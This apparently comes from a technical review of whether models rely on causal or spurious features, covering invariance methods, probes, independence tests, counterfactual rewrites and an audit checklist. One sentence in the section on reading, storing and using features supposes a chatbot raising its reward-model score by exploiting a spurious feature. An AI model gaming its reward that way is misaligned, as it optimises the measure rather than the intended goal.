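Eight tasks had enough training domains to test IRM, V-REx and three other causally motivated methods. None of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any task. In three of the eight, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a model trained on one of the hand-picked feature sets. Nastl and Hardt suggest that IRM may have found similar causal features or may have predicted badly.

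Results from Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point to the second explanation. Their study, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, used some of the same tasks. It compared an ordinary network trained with ERM, the group-robust method GroupDRO, and IRM. These are three of the five tasks for which they tuned the settings, with accuracy in the training domains followed by accuracy in the new one:

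| Task | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 82.9%, 81.5% | 82.7%, 80.2% | 67.9%, 60.2% |
| Unemployment | 97.3%, 96.0% | 97.3%, 96.1% | 96.6%, 94.8% |
| Diabetes | 87.7%, 83.2% | 87.5%, 82.9% | 42.5%, 43.5% |

IRM's scores on income and unemployment were identical across five random seeds, which suggests that the network predicted the same label for everyone. The diabetes scores fit this too. If 87.3% of people in the training domains do not have diabetes, two runs that always predict "no" and three that always predict "yes" would average 42.5%, with a standard deviation of about 36.5 points, which matches the mean and spread that Reddy and colleagues report. IRM probably collapsed to a constant prediction, as it can when the penalty is too strong, so its low scores are weak evidence about the value of invariant features.

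Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that search for causes automatically. Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which tests whether features are independent given others, did so in four of 14, and FCI, a variant that allows for hidden confounders, in one of 14. PC classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect. Models trained on these selections never beat models trained on the arguably causal features.

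### Checking for misclassified features

Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain their results. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these feature sets performed significantly better than the full set in a new domain.

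The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool, and the domains are schools. Every subset of features that transferred better than the full set left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so here models transferred better without a causal feature. Nastl and Hardt don't explain why. One possibility is that schools differ in which skills they teach well, so a skill that is hard for students at one school is easy at another.

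These checks cover errors in sorting the features that the datasets contain. They cannot reveal the effect of a cause that nobody measured.

### The reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results do not contradict causal theory, because the chosen features did not meet its conditions. For three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full models, they examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label differs between domains. Several supposedly causal features had some of the largest differences, including birthplace and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with memory or sight in a task about public health insurance. For many non-causal features, the relation changed little or not at all, so a model that used them gained reliable information.

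Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the sorting was wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. A third possibility is that a causal feature can look unstable when examined alone, because in theory only the label's relation to *all* its causes together has to stay the same. For example, if a disease depends on smoking and age in the same way everywhere, it will still be more common among smokers in a town with older residents.

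They also ran a simulation in which the label is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all features won. When s became −1, the model that used only x won. If x and r are independent, we can also work out what happens between these extremes. The error from ignoring r is proportional to s², and the error from trusting the training relation is proportional to (1 − s)². Using all features is therefore better whenever s is above ½.

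However, r helps determine y in this equation, so it behaves exactly like a cause whose effect changes. The simulation shows that stable features transfer better than unstable ones, which was never in dispute, but it does not show that causal features are more stable.

Predictors built on causal features should transfer better if the data include all the causes of the label, their effect on the label stays the same, and the other features' relation to the label changes a lot. With these conditions, the claim is reasonable, but it gives little help to someone who does not know which relations will change. It also risks becoming impossible to refute if researchers say that every cause that proves unstable was wrongly classified as causal.

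### When causes alone should win

A version of the earlier three-variable example shows how large the change must be when the spurious feature is a real effect of the label. Let X₁ have variance 1, let Y be X₁ plus noise with variance 1, and let X₂ be cY plus noise with variance 1. In training, c is 1, so the best prediction from both features is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2. In a new domain, the expected squared errors are:

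| Relation between X₂ and Y in the new domain | X₁ only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, c = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weaker, c = 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Much weaker, c = 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gone, c = 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Reversed, c = −1 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

The spurious feature can still improve predictions after its relation to the target has weakened by more than half. A predictor that uses only causal features does clearly better if that relation disappears, and much better if it reverses.

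The table assumes that the effect of X₁ on Y stays the same. If this effect instead disappears in the new domain while X₂ still follows Y as before, the error of the causal predictor rises from 1 to 2, but the error of the predictor that uses both features rises only from 0.50 to 0.75. A spurious feature can therefore make a predictor more accurate and also make its error change less between domains, the pattern Nastl and Hardt found in seven tasks.

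This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the smallest error only in the *worst* case, when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal features performed better only when the shift was strong.

They offer another explanation for their results, which is that the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others if the domains are reweighted versions of one another. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as when one region has more old people, but not if the weights can also depend on the label, as they do in Colored MNIST.

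As a compromise, *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) penalises a medical model for relying on features that FCI does not mark as robust, and lets the user set the strength of the penalty. But in the paper's simulated training data, a stable symptom of the disease has exactly the same distribution given the label as a spurious feature that turns into noise at test time, so no method can tell from the training data which one to keep.

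### Hidden causes and sign consistency

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of predictors that use all features to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between domains. In one of their simulations, a hidden variable U affects both the feature X, which is 0.3U plus noise, and the label Y, which is X − 2U plus noise. The average of U is −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. If U and the noise in X both have variance 1 within each environment, Y rises by 0.45 for each unit of X within an environment but falls by 1.07 in the pooled data. A model trained on the pooled data with only X, a true cause of Y, therefore learns a relation with the wrong sign. Adding other features that U affects reduces the error because they provide partial information about U.

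To test this explanation on real data, Reddy and colleagues split the information that a prediction carries about the label into several terms, two of which matter most here. *Conditional informativeness* is how much information the features provide about the label within an environment (higher is better). *Concept shift* is how much information the environment adds about the label once the features are known (lower is better). It is zero when the sufficiency condition from earlier holds.

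*Sign consistency* then measures how reliably each term improves as the model receives more features:

1. Train a method on the causal, arguably causal and full sets of features.
2. For each of the three possible moves from a smaller set to a larger one, check whether the term changed in the beneficial direction, once on data from the training domains and once on data from the new domain.
3. Average the share of beneficial changes over the datasets.

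Six datasets give 36 checks per method, so a score of 0.89 means 32 beneficial changes. The preprint reports these averages over five random settings. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees.

| Method | Sign consistency of conditional informativeness | New-domain accuracy, causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
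| ERM network | 0.75 | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 0.69 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 0.78 | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

The accuracies support the earlier suspicion about missing causes. For XGBoost, going from causal to arguably causal features added 6.8 points, and adding the remaining features gained only 0.3. The ERM network and GroupDRO did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones, so using every feature helps less consistently without careful tuning.

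Sign consistency is weaker evidence. Reddy and colleagues describe it as counting beneficial changes when accuracy improves, but their formula does not include accuracy. IRM also scores higher on it than the ERM network, although IRM's accuracy is more than eight points lower. Concept shift had high sign consistency for every method, between 0.89 and 0.94, but the underlying concept shift estimates are doubtful. For seven of eight datasets, Reddy and colleagues estimate the concept shift in the original features as between 1.88 and 2.13. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so the true value cannot exceed 1.

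They also claim to prove that, under this kind of confounding, models should learn relations specific to each environment. The proof relies on two inequalities that can both hold only when they are equalities, so it covers only a special case. The simulation with the hidden variable supports their explanation better than the proof does.

### What held-out accuracy can replace

In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, a network that had learned exactly the features they classed as causal would have scored no better than a model trained on all the features, and often worse. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would probably have rejected it. Held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a model relies on causes. These tasks all use tables with named columns, and Nastl and Hardt leave open whether the same holds for images.

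Accuracy is more informative if the spurious relation reverses in the test domain, as the previous section explained, but the important reversal may happen only after people start using the model. Nastl and Hardt point to a dataset of pneumonia patients from 78 US hospitals, which researchers used to predict who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. Holding out one of these hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since asthma would have predicted survival there too. The relation would have broken down only when doctors followed the model and sent patients with asthma home.

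## Testing the split directly when no causal labels exist

Some tests examine the representation itself, or how the output responds to changes in the input, rather than accuracy in a new domain. These tests don't require a label for every causal feature, but most work only on a spurious attribute that someone has identified and can record or alter.

### Reading, storing and using a feature

Suppose each example has a causal bit C, which determines the label, and a spurious bit S. Each bit is 1 half the time, and the two agree in 80% of examples. Compare three models:

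- The *causal-only* model represents C and gives the score C.
- The *stores-both* model represents C and S but also gives the score C.
- The *uses-both* model represents C and S and gives the score 0.7C + 0.3S.

We can train a probe to predict S from each representation and compare its predictions with the best guess from C alone. We can then flip S while holding C fixed.

| Test | Causal-only | Stores-both | Uses-both |
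|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy in reading S | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Gain over guessing the majority within each value of C | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Change in score when S flips | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The probe recovers S from the causal-only model with 80% accuracy, above the 50% expected by chance, only because S correlates with C. Among examples with C = 1, S is 1 in 80% of cases, so always guessing 1 does just as well, and the probe's accuracy is not evidence of leakage. The other two models do store S, but only the flip shows that one of them uses it.

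Reading a feature, storing it and using it are therefore different. Accuracy would not distinguish the three models. With a cut-off of 0.5, the uses-both model classifies every example by C, so all three make the same predictions even where S reverses. The difference matters when the score itself has consequences. For example, a chatbot trained to maximize the uses-both model's score could add 0.3 to its score by setting S to 1.

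### Probes for leakage

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* follows the usual procedure of freezing a trained network's features and training a new head, or probe, on them to predict an attribute such as age or race. This procedure assumes that the attribute has labels and that the probe can find whatever the network stores.

A probe that is too simple can pass a bad model. The uses-both model's score, for example, takes the values 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. From that score alone, a probe with a single cut-off predicts S correctly 90% of the time, while a lookup table predicts it perfectly. A probe that is too flexible may fail a good model, because it can learn the task itself.

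As a control, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned a random label to each word type and subtracted the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts. The gap can be small even when the representation makes the real task much easier. In a comparison by Voita and Titov (2020), accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one, but encoding the labels with the probe took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the random one.

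Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a representation stores a feature, not that the predictor uses it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes accurately read properties that a synthetic task did not need. A stored spurious feature that the original head ignores can still be a risk if other people will train new heads on the representation, since those heads may use it. *SHORTKIT-ML* raises this concern about large pretrained models in medicine.

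In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether the information a network stores about a patient's age affects its behaviour. They trained 125 versions of a network that detects fluid around the lungs, each with a second head that predicts age. Strengthening that head's training signal made the network store more about age, and reversing the signal made it store less. They then measured how much the error rates varied with age.

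They repeated this on data in which patients with fluid were 11 years older on average than those without, and on data balanced by age. Among networks from which a probe could predict age with similar accuracy (an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data, a gap that the probe's error alone would not have revealed.

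This method compares many retrained networks, so it evaluates the training procedure more than any single finished model. Its conclusion can also depend on a significance threshold. Brown and colleagues found a shortcut in the original X-ray data, where the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.22 (p = 0.016), but not in a model for diagnosing acne, where it was −0.18 (p = 0.075). Those correlations are too close to support opposite conclusions with much confidence.

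### Conditional independence tests

The second row of the table is an informal test of whether a representation is independent of S given C. Applying the same test to a model's output comes closer to showing whether the model uses S. The stores-both model fails on its representation but passes on its output, and the uses-both model fails on both.

In practice nobody has recorded C, so researchers usually condition on the label. This works if the causal and spurious features are independent given the label, as in Colored MNIST. Otherwise the test can reject a good model. Suppose the recorded label matches C only 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to S. Among examples with label 1, always guessing that S is 1 is right 74% of the time, while guessing that S equals C is right 80% of the time. This six-point gain makes the causal-only model seem to leak information about S.

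Researchers with data from several environments can test conditional invariance or sufficiency. Testing conditional invariance means conditioning on the label, which is much easier when the label takes only a few values. They can then split the data by label, run an ordinary independence test such as HSIC in each group, and shuffle the environment assignments within each group to estimate what results chance would produce. Sutherland (2026) proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that when the conditioning variable is discrete, a test can limit false alarms at any sample size and still detect every dependence, given enough data.

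Testing sufficiency requires conditioning on the representation, which is usually continuous, so each value tends to occur only once. Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate below a set limit for all continuous distributions, it cannot detect any dependence at a rate above that limit. Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee, that the false-alarm rate becomes acceptable for each distribution separately as the sample grows. Sutherland proved that any such test still flags some dependent distributions hardly more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. A test can still work for dependences above a chosen size.

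He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, explain how these tests can fail in practice. Like SaCRL, common tests predict both variables from the conditioning variable, then check whether the prediction errors are dependent. If both predictions are wrong in similar places, their errors are correlated and the test gives a false positive. This happened in 21% of runs in one simulation, while the usual target is 5%. The tests can also miss real dependence when two variables are positively correlated in one region and negatively in another, because the average may be zero. He and colleagues found that tuning a test to detect such patterns could also increase false positives.

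Testing sufficiency for a whole representation is therefore unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues use a more practical check, which sorts the outputs into a few bins and compares the labels in each bin across environments, although it misses differences inside a bin. None of these tests can detect a spurious feature whose relation to the label is the same in every available environment.

### Counterfactual pairs

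Flipping S was the only test that separated all the models that use S from those that don't. On real data, this test requires a *counterfactual pair*: two inputs that differ in one attribute and agree in everything else that matters. If the attribute is spurious, the model should give both inputs the same score.

People increasingly use language models to write such pairs, but the edits are imperfect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that begins with a vowel and contains many typos. A reward model scored it −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two reviews suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typos probably account for the difference.

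Their remedy is to rewrite twice:

1. Rewrite the response so that the attribute changes.
2. Rewrite the result so that the attribute changes back.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and leave out the original.

The second rewrite of the film review began with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect fell to zero. Reber and colleagues then added typos to more and more words in reviews that began with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from single rewrites and from comparing group averages became increasingly wrong. When they applied the method to leading reward models, they estimated a much smaller effect of length than they got by comparing group averages.

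The proof assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. Suppose making an answer more helpful always adds 50 words and making it less helpful always removes 50. The two rewrites then differ in length as well as helpfulness, and rewriting twice does not correct the error. The quality of an edit also has no ground truth, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) filters edits automatically and then has people rate the ones that remain.

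A predictor can also use the attribute even when the average effect is zero. For example, changing S might raise the score by 0.3 for half the examples and lower it by 0.3 for the rest. It therefore helps to also look at the size of individual changes and compare them with the changes from a rewrite that leaves S unchanged.

For images, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses generated medical images to simulate a change of scanner or patient group. These tests predicted the direction and relative size of real drops in performance more consistently than altering brightness or contrast did. The paper limits this conclusion to the kinds of shift the generator represents. A generator trained on the same biased data could also change the signs of disease when it changes the scanner, which would make a good classifier look unstable.

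### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a test that should find nothing. For an image classifier, one control is to cover the animal and have the classifier predict from the background alone. Its predictions should be no more accurate than a constant guess.

This control can be too harsh. If we replace C with the neutral value 0.5, the uses-both model scores 0.35 or 0.65 depending on S, and its classification is right 80% of the time. But when C is present, S never changes its classification. The control shows only that a model *can* fall back on the background, not that the background affects its ordinary decisions. A cow-shaped mask would reveal the cow's outline too, so a model that uses only the outline could fail the control. The control can also be too lenient. A model that depends heavily on background might give a constant output for a masked picture because the picture is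 unlike anything in its training data.

Training a *new* model on the background alone tests the dataset rather than the original model. The text-only reward model described earlier showed that the answers could be predicted from the text, but not how much the full model depended on the text.

Negative controls can also check the testing procedure itself. For example, the initial vowel in the film reviews should have no effect on a reward model, so a procedure that finds an effect is picking up something else.

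In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) vary the training data as a control. Their images of cancer tissue come from several medical centres, whose scanners and stains leave recognisable traces. They train one model without any images from a given centre and another without that centre's images of one cancer type. If the second model makes more mistakes than the first on the missing type, it may have learned to associate the centre with the types it saw there.

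The score is the change in error for the excluded type minus the average change for the included types. Suppose the error on the excluded type rises from 20% to 45%, while the average error on the others falls from 20% to 10%. The score is 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35, on a scale from −2 to 2. If the error on the excluded type had stayed at 20%, the score would still be 0.10, even though extra images from a centre can help with the included types for legitimate reasons. Removing one type from one centre also creates a new spurious correlation, so the procedure measures how readily this kind of network learns such a shortcut, which may differ from how much a model trained on the full data relies on one.

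### T-MEX

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* treats a representation as a set of measurements of causal variables, much as a thermometer reading measures temperature. Its score, T-MEX, tests whether each learned variable measures only the causal variables it should:

1. State which causal variables each learned variable is supposed to measure.
2. For every learned variable and every causal variable, test whether the two are independent given all the other causal variables.
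3. Count the disagreements between the test results and the statement in step 1.

A perfect representation should score close to zero. In one simulation, an encoder was meant to measure only Z₁, which causes both Z₂ and Z₃. Each of the two links that should be absent had a 5% false-alarm rate, so a perfect encoder would score 0.1 on average.

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
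|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Well trained, then mixed with Z₂ and Z₃ | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The well-trained encoder predicts Z₂ and Z₃ well because Z₁ influences them. The mixed encoder has a lower R² for both, even though it contains them. A correlation score measures how well a learned variable predicts Z₂, while T-MEX tests whether that variable adds information about Z₂ beyond what the other causal variables provide. This is the same distinction as between the first two rows of the three-model table.

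T-MEX needs measured values of the causal variables, so it cannot evaluate a representation of X-rays when nobody knows what those variables are. It also needs a statistically powerful test, because failing to find a link counts in the representation's favour. With a kernel-based test instead, the barely trained encoder's score fell from 1.18 to 0.16, close to a perfect encoder's score. The paper calls the results consistent because the ranking of the three encoders did not change, but anyone evaluating that encoder alone would probably have accepted it. The score also does not measure the size of a leak, so with enough data a trivial leak counts as much as a serious one.

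A narrower version of the test is more practical. The paper tested whether a classifier's prediction of grooming in the ant videos depended on chemical exposure once the true behaviour was known. This requires labels for the behaviour and the exposure, but no list of the hidden variables behind the video. Among classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those that passed gave less biased estimates of the effect of exposure (p = 0.0047). The classifiers shared the same videos and frozen image features, so this p-value probably overstates the certainty.

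### An invariance score that needs no causal variables

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a way to assess an invariant representation when the distribution of inputs shifts. If the average label given Φ is the same in environments e and e′, data from e′ can predict the average label in e. We only have to weight each input by how much more common it is in e. Let q(e, e′) be this prediction and q(e, e) the average computed within e. The score is

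CRIC = Σ [q_Φ(e, e′) − q_Φ(e, e)]² / Σ [q_X(e, e′) − q_X(e, e)]²,

where the sums cover all pairs of environments and q_X uses the raw input in place of the representation. Zero is the ideal, and ERM scores 1 by definition. A constant representation also scores zero, so Tang and Liu recommend considering accuracy as well. On US stock data with each year as an environment, IRM scored 0.36 and V-REx 0.14 in the test years.

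The method for estimating the score has a serious problem. The definition uses each environment's own relation between features and labels, but the estimate replaces these relations with the outputs of one trained predictor and uses no labels. With accurate weights, the numerator is then zero for any predictor. Suppose a predictor outputs the spurious bit S, which is 1 for 50% of inputs in e′ and 80% in e. Its average output in e is 0.8, and the weighted average from e′ is also 0.5 × (0.8/0.5) = 0.8. The two averages are equal no matter how unstable the relation between S and the label is.

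In practice, only error from limited data and imperfect weights remains, and it tends to be smaller for predictors whose outputs vary less. That could explain the low scores of IRM and V-REx even if neither method improved invariance. In Tang and Liu's simulations, the true averages are all zero, so the exact score would be zero divided by zero.

Even with the original definition, comparing averages can miss instability. In Colored MNIST, half the images are red and half the labels are 1 in both training environments. A model that learns to predict the label from colour in one environment therefore gets the average label right in the other, even though colour is the unstable feature. The binned comparison of labels described above is a better test.

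### Do interpretability methods isolate known concepts?

Some researchers hope to find separate features inside a model that is already trained. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible, using generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area they knew. They studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, mainly with *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks that represent a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

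The separation looked good by the usual correlational scores. Most features responded to one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then increased the feature most correlated with each concept and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed.

They define *selectivity* as the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in values of the other concepts. The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders and models, so the unintended changes usually added up to more than the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "science", so a selectivity of 0.3 still means the typical unintended change was less than half the intended one.

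Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interact. Yet each feature still affected several concepts. This is good evidence that neither a correlational score nor a lack of interaction shows that one concept can be changed without affecting others.

The size of the problem in ordinary use is less clear. In the main test, Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest normal value, which may push the model into states it would never otherwise reach. They also measured the effects with probes rather than in generated text, and a probe for one concept might respond to another. The study tests deliberate control of a feature, so it does not directly show which concepts the model uses when nobody intervenes.

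### An audit in order

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model for detecting collapsed lungs relies on chest drains. It should choose the tolerances before seeing any results, and then work through these steps:

1. *Check the tests.* Apply them to an attribute that should not matter, and to a copy of the model trained with an artificial marker that predicts the label. If a test finds an effect of the harmless attribute or misses the marker, the fault is in the test and nothing counts against the model yet.
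2. *Cover the lungs.* If the model still detects collapsed lungs better than a constant guess would, count this as a warning and find out which visible features make it possible.
3. *Probe the representation for drains within each diagnosis.* A clear gain over guessing the majority counts against the representation if other teams will build on it. For a finished model with a fixed head, it only identifies a feature to test further.
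4. *Compare the model's scores with and without drains within each diagnosis, at each hospital.* A difference counts against the model unless something legitimate explains it, for example that patients with drains had larger collapses.
5. *Add and remove drains in matched images.* If the score changes by more than it does after an equally large edit elsewhere, this is the strongest evidence against the model, provided that a radiologist confirms the lungs look the same.
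6. *Edit the lungs and leave the drain alone.* A score that barely moves counts against the model. This step is essential because a model with a constant output would pass steps 2 to 5.
7. *Test at a hospital where drains are rare or have a different relation to the diagnosis.* A large drop in accuracy counts against the model even if it passed every earlier step, because the cause may be a spurious feature that nobody thought to name.
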